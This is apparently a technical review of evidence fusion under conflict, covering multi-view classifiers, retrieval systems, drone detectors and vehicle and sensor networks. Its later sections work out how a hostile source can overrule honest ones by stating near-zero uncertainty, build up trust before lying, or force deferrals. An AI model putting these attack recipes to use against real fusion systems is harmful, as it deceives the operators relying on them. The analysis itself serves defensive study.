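| CUB | 10 bird species | A picture and a text description |
| CalTech | 10 kinds of object | Features from two image-recognition networks |
| Scene15 | 15 kinds of place | Three sets of image features |
| PIE | 68 people | Three sets of features of a photo of the face |

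In every dataset except CUB, the views are different measurements of one image, so the conflicts in these tests are mostly artificial. The datasets also have at least ten labels each, whereas the file has two, but the fusion arithmetic is the same. If one view gives 0.80 to one person in PIE and another gives 0.90 to a different person, Dempster's rule produces 0.286 for the first person, 0.643 for the second and 0.071 for uncertainty, as it does for the file.

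The same amount of evidence gives a different uncertainty when the number of labels K changes, because u = K/S depends on K. Twenty units of evidence give a u of 0.09 with two labels and 0.77 with 68. To reach source 2's u of 0.10, a network needs 18 units for a yes-or-no question but 612 for the 68 labels of PIE. If a network outputs similar amounts of evidence in both settings, its u will be much lower with two labels, and confident contradictions will be more common.

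Disagreement is also a weaker sign of error when there are only two labels. Two classifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree with each other. With 68 labels and evenly spread errors, they would choose the same wrong label only once in 67 times. If each classifier is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, they agree on a wrong answer in 1% of cases with two labels and 0.015% with 68.

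### Early tests used noise

Han and colleagues showed that combining views improves accuracy. On PIE, their method reached 92.0%, compared with 84.4% for the best single-view evidential classifier. To test the uncertainty u, they added strong random noise to half of the test cases. The noisy cases generally had a higher u than the clean ones, and accuracy improved when they kept only predictions with a low u.

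A good evidential classifier outputs less evidence when its input is noisy. A swapped view is clear but shows the wrong thing, so it doesn't lower the evidence in this way, and any rise in the uncertainty u has to come from the fusion rule.

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy over ten runs on conflicting data, in which views were noisy or swapped. On the conflicting version of PIE, Dempster's rule scored 61.65% and their averaging method scored 84.00%, compared with 91.85% and 94.71% on clean data. The gap was about as large on the conflicting version of HMDB, a dataset of human actions on video (47.2% against 70.8%), but HMDB also had a large gap on clean data. The gap was smaller on the other four conflicting datasets, for example 42.3% against 57.0% on Scene15 and 90.2% against 92.4% on CalTech.

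The fusion rule may not explain the large gap on PIE, since the two methods also differ in their training loss. Averaging lost its large lead when Bezirganyan and colleagues ran both rules on PIE with one view swapped in every case. Dempster's rule got 91.40%, while averaging got 84.41% in pairs and 91.69% with all three views at once. The studies built their test sets differently, but the advantage of averaging depends on the set-up.

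Xu and colleagues also present a plot as evidence that their u is reliable under conflict. They made the "conflictive" cases by adding noise of increasing strength to half of the CUB test set, and u rose with the noise. Han and colleagues had used the same test. It shows that uncertain views raise the average, which follows from the averaging formula, but it does not test what happens when two confident views contradict each other.

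### Does u separate conflicting cases from clean ones?

Bezirganyan and colleagues trained the networks on five datasets, built a conflicting test set by swapping a random view in every case, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average AUC. Their own method, discounted belief fusion, lowers the weight of conflicting sources before averaging. Its results here use λ = 1.

| Fusion rule | CalTech | HandWritten | PIE | CUB | Scene15 |
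|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Cumulative | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Averaging, in pairs | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Averaging, at once | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Discounted belief fusion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Most of these results agree with the arithmetic. Under cumulative and averaging fusion, u does not depend on which labels the views support, so we should expect an AUC near 0.5. Dempster's rule does better on CalTech because its u is higher when the views conflict than when they agree, though still lower than the u of either input. That difference is enough to raise the AUC, which compares swapped cases only with clean ones.

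PIE is the exception. Under cumulative fusion, u depends only on the total evidence, so an AUC of 0.35 means that a swapped case had more total evidence than a clean one in about 65% of comparisons. The swap therefore both created a conflict and changed the amount of evidence. For the four standard rules, the change in evidence outweighed any effect of the conflict, so a user who trusted low values of u would have preferred the swapped cases.

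Discounted belief fusion separates clean cases from swapped ones perfectly on CalTech but fails on Scene15 and CUB. Bezirganyan and colleagues attribute this difference to each view's uncertainty, u, before fusion. On CalTech, both views have very low u, so a swap creates high conflict. On Scene15, all the views are uncertain, so a swap creates little conflict, and the fused u is high for clean cases too. On CUB, one view is confident and the other is not, which also keeps conflict low.

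The CUB result is the more serious failure, because accuracy falls from 89% to 52% when a view is swapped. We would expect roughly this drop if the system always followed the confident view, which is the swapped one about half the time. In those cases the system is confidently wrong, and the only view that could contradict it is too uncertain to register as a conflict.

The choice of fusion rule had little effect on accuracy. On the swapped CalTech cases, all five rules scored between 60% and 62%, compared with about 99% on clean data. Discounting therefore didn't improve accuracy, but on CalTech it did mark the cases in which the system was hardly better than choosing at random between its two views.

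### The effect of the output function

The comparison between the rules is less even than it looks in the table, because the baselines used an output function called softplus, as in the original papers, while discounted belief fusion used the exponential function, which grows much faster. If a network's raw output for one label is 5 and the evidence for the others is close to zero, softplus gives about 5 units of evidence and the exponential gives 148. On PIE, which has 68 labels, u is then 0.93 with softplus and 0.31 with the exponential.

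Bezirganyan and colleagues report results for both functions.

| Fusion rule and output function | CalTech | HandWritten | PIE | CUB | Scene15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, exponential | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Discounted, softplus | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Averaging, exponential | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Averaging, softplus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

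With softplus, discounting still helps a lot on CalTech and HandWritten, but its advantage on PIE disappears. The exponential alone makes averaging slightly worse. Discounting by conflict works only if the networks' opinions are confident enough to conflict, which depends partly on the activation function the designer picks.

### Training on conflicting data

Clean training data is also unusual in practice. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put conflicts into both the training and the test data. They used eight datasets with ten runs each, and replaced all but two views in up to 60% of cases. On HandWritten, four of the six views are wrong in those cases.

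Their method gives up opinions altogether. Each network outputs a membership m_k between 0 and 1 for every label, and the memberships need not sum to 1. From these the method computes a credibility for each label,

c_k = (m_k + 1 − the largest other membership)/2,

and defines uncertainty as the average entropy of the credibilities. It then averages the views' memberships, with more weight for views that are certain and that resemble the other views. During training, it also looks for cases in which a view has an unusually high loss over many rounds, treats that view as probably mismatched, and trains again with less weight on it.

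With two labels the credibilities sum to 1, so this uncertainty is the binary entropy of the first credibility, in bits. If we use the two sources' projected probabilities as memberships for the file, the fused credibility of x is 0.47 and the uncertainty is 0.997, so the method would clearly flag the file. But like any entropy, this uncertainty would be just as high if neither source had any evidence.

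On HandWritten, accuracy fell from 99.1% with no conflict to 92.3% with 60% conflict. It fell from 98.8% to 80.2% for an improved version of the 2021 method with Dempster's rule, and from 98.7% to 78.6% for the averaging method of Xu and colleagues. On PIE at 60% conflict, accuracy was 58.6% with Dempster's rule and 56.6% with averaging, so averaging had no advantage over Dempster's rule on either dataset.

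Duan and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separates clean from conflicting cases, using the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. This false positive rate is 0% for a perfect measure and 95% for one no better than chance.

| Method | HandWritten | Fashion | Scene15 | LandUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUNED (evidential) | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SAEML (evidential) | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
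| Earlier fuzzy method | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.604 | 0.703 |
| Robust fuzzy method | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.490 | 0.573 |

The uncertainty from the two recent evidential methods is almost useless for this purpose. The earlier fuzzy method does much better, even though it has no training step for finding mismatched views, so much of the improvement probably comes from measuring uncertainty by entropy. The rest may depend on having seen similar conflicts in training. Even the best method confuses about half of the cases on Scene15 and LandUse.

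### Are the views' uncertainties comparable?

Dempster's rule, cumulative fusion and averaging all assume that a unit of evidence means the same thing in every view. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* that there is no reason to expect this when networks are trained separately. In a small experiment, they fed the same features to networks that differed only in their number of layers, and the networks produced clearly different uncertainties. On a Caltech dataset, they found that views with the same estimated uncertainty differed in accuracy.

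The underlying mathematics is short. Suppose a network's evidence for the labels follows a fixed pattern with total R, and multiply it all by a factor t. The uncertainty becomes

u = K/(K + t·R),

which falls as t grows, although the evidence favours the same labels in the same proportions. Training rewards each network for supporting the right label and does nothing to give different networks the same t.

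This could easily determine the result in the file example. If source 2's network had output a third as much evidence for the same file, with data of the same quality, it would have 6 units against x instead of 18, and its u would be 0.25. Dempster's rule would then give (0.500, 0.375, 0.125), which favours the right label.

Zhang and colleagues also report each method's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. On HandWritten, the averaging method of Xu and colleagues was 98% accurate but had a calibration error of 65 percentage points. Because it made so few mistakes, almost all of that error must be underconfidence, so its average stated confidence was only about a third. Dempster's rule was equally accurate and had a calibration error of 13 points. These figures are weak evidence about two-label problems, where much less evidence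 is enough for high confidence.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is a router, a separate network that weights each view's evidence based on all the views together. Another network takes all the views as input and adds its own evidence. Across eight datasets, their method's calibration error averaged 18.2 points, compared with 26.5 for the best earlier method. They also tried simpler fixes, such as recalibrating each view's uncertainty on held-out data or rescaling its evidence. The router was on average 0.91 points more accurate than the best of these.

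It is less clear that the router can identify which view to trust in a particular case. Its average weight for each network correlates well with that network's overall accuracy (0.78), but its weight in a single case correlates only weakly with whether the network is right (0.18). The router seems to learn mostly which views are better in general, much like the fixed discount factors of other methods. Because it averages evidence, the fused u still depends only on the weighted total, so a conflict can raise u only if it causes the router to move weight to networks with less evidence.

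### Does u measure a lack of evidence at all?

A more basic criticism concerns single evidential classifiers. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this kind of training does not reward a network for accurately estimating the uncertainty that comes from its lack of knowledge. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reach a similar conclusion. They accept that evidential classifiers can be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but say they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

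We can see the problem in the loss function. Suppose a group of training files all look the same to the network, and 90% of them are malicious. The table shows the evidence values that minimise the average loss for different weights on the penalty for wrong-label evidence.

| Weight of the penalty | Evidence for x | Evidence against x | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
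| 0.01 | 54.5 | 5.2 | 0.03 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | Tends to 0 |

This calculation does not include the number of files, so ten files and ten million files give the same u, although ten million contain far more evidence. The value of u depends on the weight of the penalty, which the designer sets, and in practice also on the length of training, the output function and the size of the network.

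The "18 units" of evidence that an evidential classifier reports are therefore not comparable to 18 observations, so the argument that u should fall as observations accumulate does not apply to them. A network's u can still be useful for ranking inputs, because those unlike the training data tend to get less evidence. But when a swapped view or a new kind of malware resembles the training data, a confident network's u stays low.

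Duan and colleagues add that u is most likely to be too low when there are few labels relative to the total evidence. The extreme case is a yes-or-no question, which has only two labels.

### Documents that disagree

Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG, their system for answering questions from retrieved documents, on questions with ambiguous or contradictory sources. The system reads five passages per question. A prompted language model assigns the evidence scores, so the scores are not trained to reflect accuracy. The system moves 60% of the conflict mass to u, and when u is high, it explains the disagreement or declines to answer. The researchers mainly compared it with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the retrieved passages but does not measure conflict between them.

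| System | Answers with unsupported claims | Conflicts explained | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Hossain and colleagues adjusted EvidentialRAG's first two figures after people checked a sample of 200 responses, so those two, unlike the others, are not raw scores. The large improvement in explaining conflicts is what we would expect from a system that measures conflict explicitly.

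The fall in unsupported claims is harder to interpret, because EvidentialRAG also abstains more often. If abstentions contain no unsupported claims, then 60% of Corrective RAG's remaining answers contain one, compared with 57% of EvidentialRAG's. On that assumption, u mainly made the system answer less often and made its answers only slightly more reliable. Hossain and colleagues reply that factual accuracy, measured by an F1 score, also rose from 38.5 to 47.1. Comparing the systems at the same abstention rate would show whether the answers themselves became much more reliable.

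Caution did little to reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. EvidentialRAG answered 53.8% of them exactly correctly on one benchmark, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG, and 49.2% on another, compared with 48.6%.

### A drone detector with nothing to discount

In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) report a test with only two labels, "drone" and "background". Their system films the sky with a colour and an infrared camera, and an evidential detector for each camera gives an opinion on every video frame. They compared discounted belief fusion with plain averaging on 91 pairs of test videos, training the system three times from different random starting points.

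Fusion raised the main accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 for infrared alone and 0.598 for colour alone. But discounting made no difference on any measure, because the conflict mass did not exceed 0.00000012 in any frame. Changing the strength of the discount had no effect either.

Suttorp and colleagues identify two causes. First, a drone is visible in about 94% of the colour frames and 99% of the infrared frames, so when both cameras detect something they nearly always agree. Second, the system assigns the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1) to a camera that detects nothing, and a vacuous opinion cannot conflict with any other. In 16% to 22% of frames, exactly one camera detects nothing, so the cameras disagree in the ordinary sense but their opinions do not conflict.

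The vacuous opinion is reasonable if cameras often miss drones, because a lack of detection is then weak evidence that the sky is empty. But it also means that when one camera falsely detects a drone, the other camera's failure to detect one doesn't count against it. In test frames without a drone, the fused system correctly reported none 69% of the time, compared with 89% for the infrared camera and 94% for the colour camera. The fused u never exceeded 0.046 in validation frames that the system labelled as containing a drone, so the planned cut-off for uncertain detections never took effect.

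If the system instead treated one camera's silence as moderate evidence against a drone, say (0, 0.5, 0.5), a confident detection of (0.99, 0, 0.01) by the other camera would produce a conflict mass of 0.495. Whether any conflict registers depends on how the designers convert silence into an opinion before fusion.

### Does disagreement find errors?

Swapped-view tests measure how well uncertainty detects conflicts that researchers planted, but a person reviewing doubtful cases needs to find errors. On HandWritten, discounted belief fusion separates swapped from clean cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but its accuracy is 97.6% on both because the other five views outweigh the swapped one. A reviewer who checked the flagged cases would therefore find almost nothing to correct.

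*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) compares two ways of choosing which cases to review in an ensemble, a group of models that answer the same question. When reviewers could check 10% of the cases, choosing by the models' disagreement alone found 13 to 65 fewer of every 100 errors than choosing by entropy.

Under linear pooling, the entropy of the averaged probability equals the sources' average entropy plus their disagreement, so choosing by disagreement alone throws away the first part. Suppose ten models judge two files:

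| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for x | All ten give 0.65 | Nine give 0.99, one gives 0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Disagreement (bits) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Chance of error if the average is right | 35% | 10% |

Choosing files for review by disagreement gives the reviewer file B, while choosing by entropy gives them file A, whose prediction is more than three times as likely to be wrong. Models trained on similar data will often be unsure about the same cases, so cases like file A should be common.

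Separate views can also disagree because of a fault, such as a broken camera, so a conflict measure is useful, but it should not be the only alarm. It misses cases where every source is unsure, and on CUB it also missed contradictions where one view was unsure. When review time is limited, a system should rank cases by the entropy of the fused probability and report the conflict beside it, so that the reviewer knows whether to look for a faulty source or for more evidence. Neither number helps when all the sources are confident in the same wrong label, and when there are only two labels, sources that are all wrong always choose the same one.

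## What can an attacker who controls one source do?

In the experiments so far, sources were mostly wrong by accident, because of noise, a swapped view or poor training. An attacker who controls a source chooses both the label and the confidence it reports. Most fusion rules give more confident sources more influence, so a system has to defend against false confidence as well as false labels.

### Stated confidence has no upper limit

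Suppose two honest sources both have source 1's opinion on the malicious file, (0.80, 0, 0.20). Dempster's rule fuses them into (0.96, 0, 0.04). An attacker who wants the file to pass as harmless controls a third source, which reports (0, 1−t, t) for any t the attacker likes. Before rescaling, the products are 0.96·t for x, 0.04·(1−t) for not-x and 0.04·t for "don't know". The false label wins if

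0.04·(1−t) > 0.96·t,

which simplifies to t < 0.04. At t = 0.001, the fused opinion is (0.023, 0.976, 0.001). One hostile source has overruled two honest ones, and the result has less uncertainty than the honest pair had.

Adding honest sources makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. With n honest sources, the attacker needs t below 0.2^n, which is 0.00032 when n = 5. The attacker can report a value that small without any evidence for it.

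Cumulative fusion is easier to attack. The two honest sources together have 16 units of evidence, while an attacker's source that reports an uncertainty of t contributes 2/t − 2 units, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. The false label wins when this exceeds 16, which happens at any t below 0.111. Averaging fusion has the same threshold because it divides the evidence on both sides by the same number.

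A cap on each source's evidence helps only if it is close to the amount honest sources have. Under Usama and Jung's cap of 1,000 units, the attacker could still overrule three honest sources under Dempster's rule and 124 under cumulative fusion. With a cap of 10 units, cumulative fusion ranks the honest pair's label first, at (0.571, 0.357, 0.071), but the same cap would discard almost half the evidence of an honest source with 18 units.

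### Forced errors and blocked decisions

Yager's rule, which moves conflict to uncertainty, protects the label better. If the system fuses the honest pair first and the hostile source last, the result at t = 0.001 is (0.001, 0.040, 0.959). The false label can never get more than 0.04, which is the uncertainty left after fusing the honest pair. But u is about 0.96, so if the system acts only when u is low, the attacker can't choose the label but can block every decision that uses the hostile source.

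Even the first half of that holds only if the system abstains. The projected probability of x is 0.48, so a system that always picks the more likely label would still classify the file as harmless.

The attack also depends on when the hostile report arrives. If it arrives before the second honest one and the system fuses reports in order of arrival, Yager's rule gives (0.640, 0.040, 0.320), which favours the right label. An attacker who can choose when to report will therefore report last.

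The table compares the rules at t = 0.001. "Discount" means scaling every source down to a reliability of 0.9, then applying Dempster's rule. Discounted belief fusion, which lowers the weight of conflicting sources, uses an exponent of 1.

| Rule | Honest pair alone | With the hostile source | P(x) with the hostile source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | (0.960, 0, 0.040) | (0.023, 0.976, 0.001) | 0.02 |
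| Cumulative | (0.889, 0, 0.111) | (0.008, 0.991, 0.001) | 0.01 |
| Averaging, at once | (0.800, 0, 0.200) | (0.008, 0.989, 0.003) | 0.01 |
| Yager, hostile source last | (0.960, 0, 0.040) | (0.001, 0.040, 0.959) | 0.48 |
| Discount | (0.922, 0, 0.078) | (0.543, 0.411, 0.046) | 0.57 |
| Discounted belief fusion | (0.800, 0, 0.200) | (0.158, 0.023, 0.818) | 0.57 |

The fixed discount gives every source an uncertainty of at least 0.1, whatever it states, so the honest label x stays narrowly ahead even at t = 0, with a fused belief of 0.540. But P(x) has dropped from 0.96 to 0.57, so the attack would still block a system that needs a probability of 0.9 to act. Because u is only 0.046, that system would have to check P to detect the problem.

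Capping each source's influence works only if enough sources are honest. A bare majority is too few, because hostile sources all claim the maximum confidence while honest ones report their actual confidence. After the discount, each honest source has an uncertainty of 0.28 and each hostile one about 0.10. Dempster's rule multiplies these within each group, so the honest label wins only if honest sources outnumber hostile ones by more than about 1.8 to 1. A stronger discount of 0.5 reduces this ratio to 1.4 to 1, but without an attacker the honest pair then has an uncertainty of 0.36 instead of 0.04. The attacker must also be unable to create extra sources, because capping each source does little to limit an attacker who controls twenty.

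An attacker can also exploit discounts based on each source's track record. Suppose the hostile source told the truth in 99 of its last 100 reports, which earns it a reliability of 0.98. Its uncertainty can then fall to about 0.02, below the honest pair's 0.04. If the honest opinions are not discounted, Dempster's rule gives (0.335, 0.651, 0.014). The attacker has reported honestly 99 times to win one case, which is worthwhile if that case matters more than the others.

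### Attacks on the data a classifier reads

If a source is a neural network, an attacker can make it confidently wrong through small changes to its input, without writing its opinion directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on classifiers that fuse several views. They attacked one randomly chosen view per case with projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error. They used ten steps and changed no feature by more than 8/255 in total.

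On the face dataset PIE, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' averaging method fell from 93.7% to 41.6% under attack. Its uncertainty also fell well below its level on clean data. This is probably because an attack that maximises the training loss also increases the evidence for the wrong label, and more evidence means lower uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that first trains an evidential network on a mixture of clean and attacked cases. This network scores each input feature by how robust it seems, and the system splits the features into "clean" and "adversarial" parts. A second network tries to repair the adversarial part, and an attention step reduces the influence of whatever that network cannot repair. Finally, the system fuses the views with Dempster's rule.

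The table gives accuracy on clean data and with one view attacked.

| Method | PIE | Scene | Leaves | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, 2021 method | 91.9% → 17.8% | 67.7% → 18.2% | 86.8% → 21.0% | 95.4% → 31.3% |
| Averaging, Xu and colleagues | 93.7% → 41.6% | 73.2% → 6.7% | 94.6% → 54.4% | 95.2% → 18.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97.8% → 89.0% | 74.4% → 48.7% | 97.9% → 87.3% | 99.0% → 91.2% |

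Neither standard rule is consistently safer, as averaging does better on PIE and Leaves but worse on Scene and Fashion. The new method also uses Dempster's rule, so its advantage comes from stopping the networks from producing confident wrong opinions. If an attack still produces one, nothing in the fusion step limits the damage. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how the method would do against an attacker who knows about the defence and designs around it.

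An attacker can also falsify the records that a system uses as evidence. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning*, rate how trustworthy a device is from the records of devices that have worked with it. To simulate colluding liars, they flipped every success and failure in up to half of the records. The accuracy of their method, which uses averaging fusion, fell by 17.1 percentage points to 68.6%, and the accuracy of a method with Dempster's rule fell the most. The methods also used different networks, so the fusion rule may not explain the whole gap. More importantly, the liars could not state their own confidence, because the system's network computed it from the records. This kept the lies within the range of ordinary evidence.

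### Insiders in vehicle networks

Vehicles that warn each other of hazards face this problem because digital signatures prove that a message comes from a registered vehicle, but not that its content is true. *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues, 2016) had each receiver check the positions that other vehicles claimed. The first check was whether the claimed position was within radio range, with high uncertainty near the edge of that range. The second was whether nearby vehicles also listed the sender as a neighbour. Cumulative fusion then added the evidence from both checks, which was relatively safe because the receiver computed the confidence of both opinions itself. In simulated Luxembourg traffic, detection hardly depended on the share of attackers, but these attackers did not cooperate, and the method often missed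 small changes of position.

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) assumes much stronger attackers. They are registered vehicles that all know each other. They report potholes and light congestion truthfully to build up trust, then hide serious hazards by reporting that nothing is there. They can also rate other vehicles falsely, giving honest ones 0 and accomplices 1.

IPEK makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose, especially over serious events. A vehicle with a trust of 0.8 that lies once about an event in the most critical class falls to 0.265, and needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover. A central authority also compares each vehicle's ratings with the median rating of the same targets, and lowers the credibility of vehicles that keep deviating from it. It then gives each rating a weight w, the rater's trust multiplied by its credibility. A rating of ℓ becomes the opinion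 (w·ℓ, w·(1−ℓ), 1−w) on whether the target is trustworthy, which projects to

P = 0.5 + w·(ℓ − 0.5).

A single rating can therefore move P at most w/2 away from 0.5. The rater can't state its own confidence, so it can't use the attack with a tiny t.

The authority fuses the ratings with Yager's rule, starting with the most trusted rater. Under this rule, the last source has the most power to raise uncertainty, so the order gives that power to the least trusted rater. Abasıkeleş-Turgut argues instead that the order stops untrusted vehicles from corrupting the result. Suppose two raters with a weight of 0.8 each support a vehicle and one with a weight of 0.3 opposes it. The opponent's low weight limits the damage, but fusing its rating last gives an uncertainty u of 0.316, compared with 0.124 when it is fused first.

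Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose Yager's rule because later evidence can reverse its results. Suppose a vehicle's recorded opinion is (0, 1, 0), meaning it is certainly risky. Under Dempster's rule, no new evidence can change that opinion unless the conflict is total. Under Yager's rule, new evidence with belief t in the vehicle changes the opinion to (0, 1−t, t), where the last value is uncertainty, and later favorable reports can turn some of that uncertainty into belief.

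The simulations used 150 vehicles and 40 hazard sites. The table covers the attacks in which vehicles falsified both reports and ratings. "Wrongly excluded" is the share of honest vehicles that the system banned. In a reversed run, attackers tended to have higher trust than honest vehicles. Reversed runs were measured with banning switched off.

| Actual share of attackers | Runs | Wrongly excluded, Yager | Wrongly excluded, Dempster | Reversed runs, Yager | Reversed runs, Dempster |
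|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 48 | 3% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 21–28% | 32 | 12% | 8% | 0 | 2 |
| 29–32% | 24 | 19% | 13% | 0 | 3 |
| 33–36% | 40 | 53% | 50% | 2 | 17 |
| 37–40% | 24 | 73% | 69% | 15 | 18 |

When honest vehicles clearly outnumber attackers, Dempster's rule mistakenly bans fewer honest vehicles than Yager's rule does. But it starts to produce reversed runs at a lower share of attackers, and those reversals are hard to undo because the rule amplifies whichever side leads. Yager's rule performs somewhat worse on average but avoids the worst outcomes. Neither rule is usable once attackers make up more than about a third of the vehicles. By then, attackers are often the majority of a particular vehicle's witnesses, so they set the median and the credibility test penalizes the honest raters. IPEK still worked with 40% attackers when they lied only in their reports and rated others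 honestly.

The credibility test mattered more than the fusion rule. When attackers, at a nominal share of 25%, lied about severe events, removing the test raised the share of honest vehicles wrongly excluded from 7.8% to 43.1%. Replacing Yager's rule with Dempster's instead lowered it to 1.0%. These results may not hold in other scenarios, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut added the test after seeing the need for it in the same simulated scenario and did not try it in another. The simulations also left out attackers who invent hazards or create false identities.

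### Trust estimated from what a source should have seen

A system can check a source by taking a median of ratings or by predicting what the source should have observed. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses predictions to check cars and roadside sensors that share the objects they detect. The attacker has valid cryptographic keys and can add false objects, delete real ones or shift their positions, with movements realistic enough to pass each sensor's own filters. The method doesn't rely on defences inside each sensor, because attackers adapt to those.

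The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) keeps a Beta distribution of trust for every sensor and every tracked object. It uses laser scans to work out which areas each sensor can see, so that a car doesn't lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind a lorry. An object gains trust when a sensor reports it and loses trust when a sensor that should have seen it does not report it. The size of the change depends on the system's trust in the sensor. Sensors in turn gain or lose trust according to whether their reports match the trusted objects, and negative evidence can count for more than positive evidence.

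Distrusted sensors then have less influence on the estimated positions. MATE flags distrusted objects but keeps tracking them internally, because deleting them would delete the evidence against the sensor that falsely reported them.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in simulated intersections with four sensors each. When one sensor reported false stationary objects, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added. When two sensors reported false moving objects, the error fell by 76% on average. In a third test, one sensor hid two real objects. The other sensors detected them, so the combined picture hardly changed, but MATE still identified the compromised sensor.

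The result with two hostile sensors out of four does not show that MATE works without an honest majority. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could confirm each other's false objects, unless sensors that the system already trusts strongly contradict them. Giving a few well-protected sensors high initial trust can make up for the lack of an honest majority. MATE also cannot cross-check a sensor that is the only one covering an area.

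Other designs look for dishonest behaviour in the network itself. In *Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks* (Ma and Liang, 2024), neighbouring drones compare the messages they receive, identify attackers and leave out their evidence. Ma and Liang assume that a dishonest drone sends the same message to all its neighbours, that it attacks throughout, and that attackers are at most a fixed fraction of any honest drone's neighbours. In the fusion step, they average the sources' masses, weighted by credibility, and combine the average with itself using Dempster's rule.

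Averaging masses instead of evidence already caps each source's influence, because no source can contribute more than 1 unit of mass. If the system failed to identify the hostile source in the file example and gave all three sources equal weight, the result would be (0.743, 0.251, 0.006). The label would be right, but repeating Dempster's rule would have reduced u to 0.006, so u could not be used to detect the attack.

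### What to do when fused uncertainty is high

A rule that raises u under attack is useful only if the system can do something better than guess when u is high. It can defer to a person, consult another source or take whichever action is safer. Each of these responses has a drawback, and an attacker can trigger them repeatedly.

Deferring disputed files to human reviewers uses up their time. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day and can review 200 by hand. If a hostile source disputes 1,000 files, reviewers can check only one in five, and the company needs a default for the rest. If it lets them through, most malicious files in the queue get through. If it blocks them, the attacker has stopped 800 files a day with false reports that take almost no effort to make.

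*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) considers people who alter their own data to get a better decision. It proves that the option to abstain never leaves the decision-maker worse off, whatever the penalty for abstaining, provided the decision-maker uses the option optimally. A fixed cut-off on u isn't optimal when an attacker can push u above it at will.

Deferrals can also help an attacker find the boundary between accepted and rejected transactions. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares a fraud filter that defers on a random 30% of transactions with one that defers on the 30% closest to the boundary. Deferring near the boundary works better against an attacker who knows where it is and wants to slip just past it. But it shows an attacker who is still looking for the boundary when they are close. The number of queries they need to locate it within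 an error of ε then grows with log(1/ε), compared with up to 1/ε under random deferral. At ε = 0.001, these are about 10 and 1,000, before other factors. The difference disappears for a filter with a single score, because an attacker can find the boundary just as quickly from the accept and reject answers.

Gaikwad points out that sending a case to manual review, asking for more documents and asking the user to try again all reveal that the system abstained. A limit on the abstention rate for ordinary traffic doesn't protect the review queue, since attackers can aim all their queries at the region where the system abstains. An attacker who sees which files a fused system sends to review could similarly learn how much conflict triggers a review.

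An attacker can also target how a system assigns cases to models or experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems that learn this assignment. Small changes to the input can send a case to a less suitable expert, or to one working with the attacker.

Consulting another source works well against a single false report. If a third honest source with source 1's opinion arrives after the attack, Yager's rule moves from (0.001, 0.040, 0.959) to (0.768, 0.008, 0.224). But if the hostile source then reports again, the result becomes (0.001, 0.232, 0.768). This blocks the decision again and gives the false label almost six times as much belief as it had after the first attack. The system should therefore accept only one report per source per case, and the attacker shouldn't be able to reach the new source. For vehicles, Abasıkeleş-Turgut suggests observations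 by roadside infrastructure.

Taking the safe action makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. With P(x) at 0.48, quarantining the file is the better choice if running malware does at least 1.1 times as much harm as quarantining a harmless file. Quarantining defeats an attacker who wants malware to run, but it helps one who wants to disrupt the company, because a false alarm about a harmless file now leads to quarantine. On the road, the safe action can be hard to identify. In their study of position checks, van der Heijden and colleagues warn that discarding messages flagged as false carries a significant safety risk, since some of them are true.

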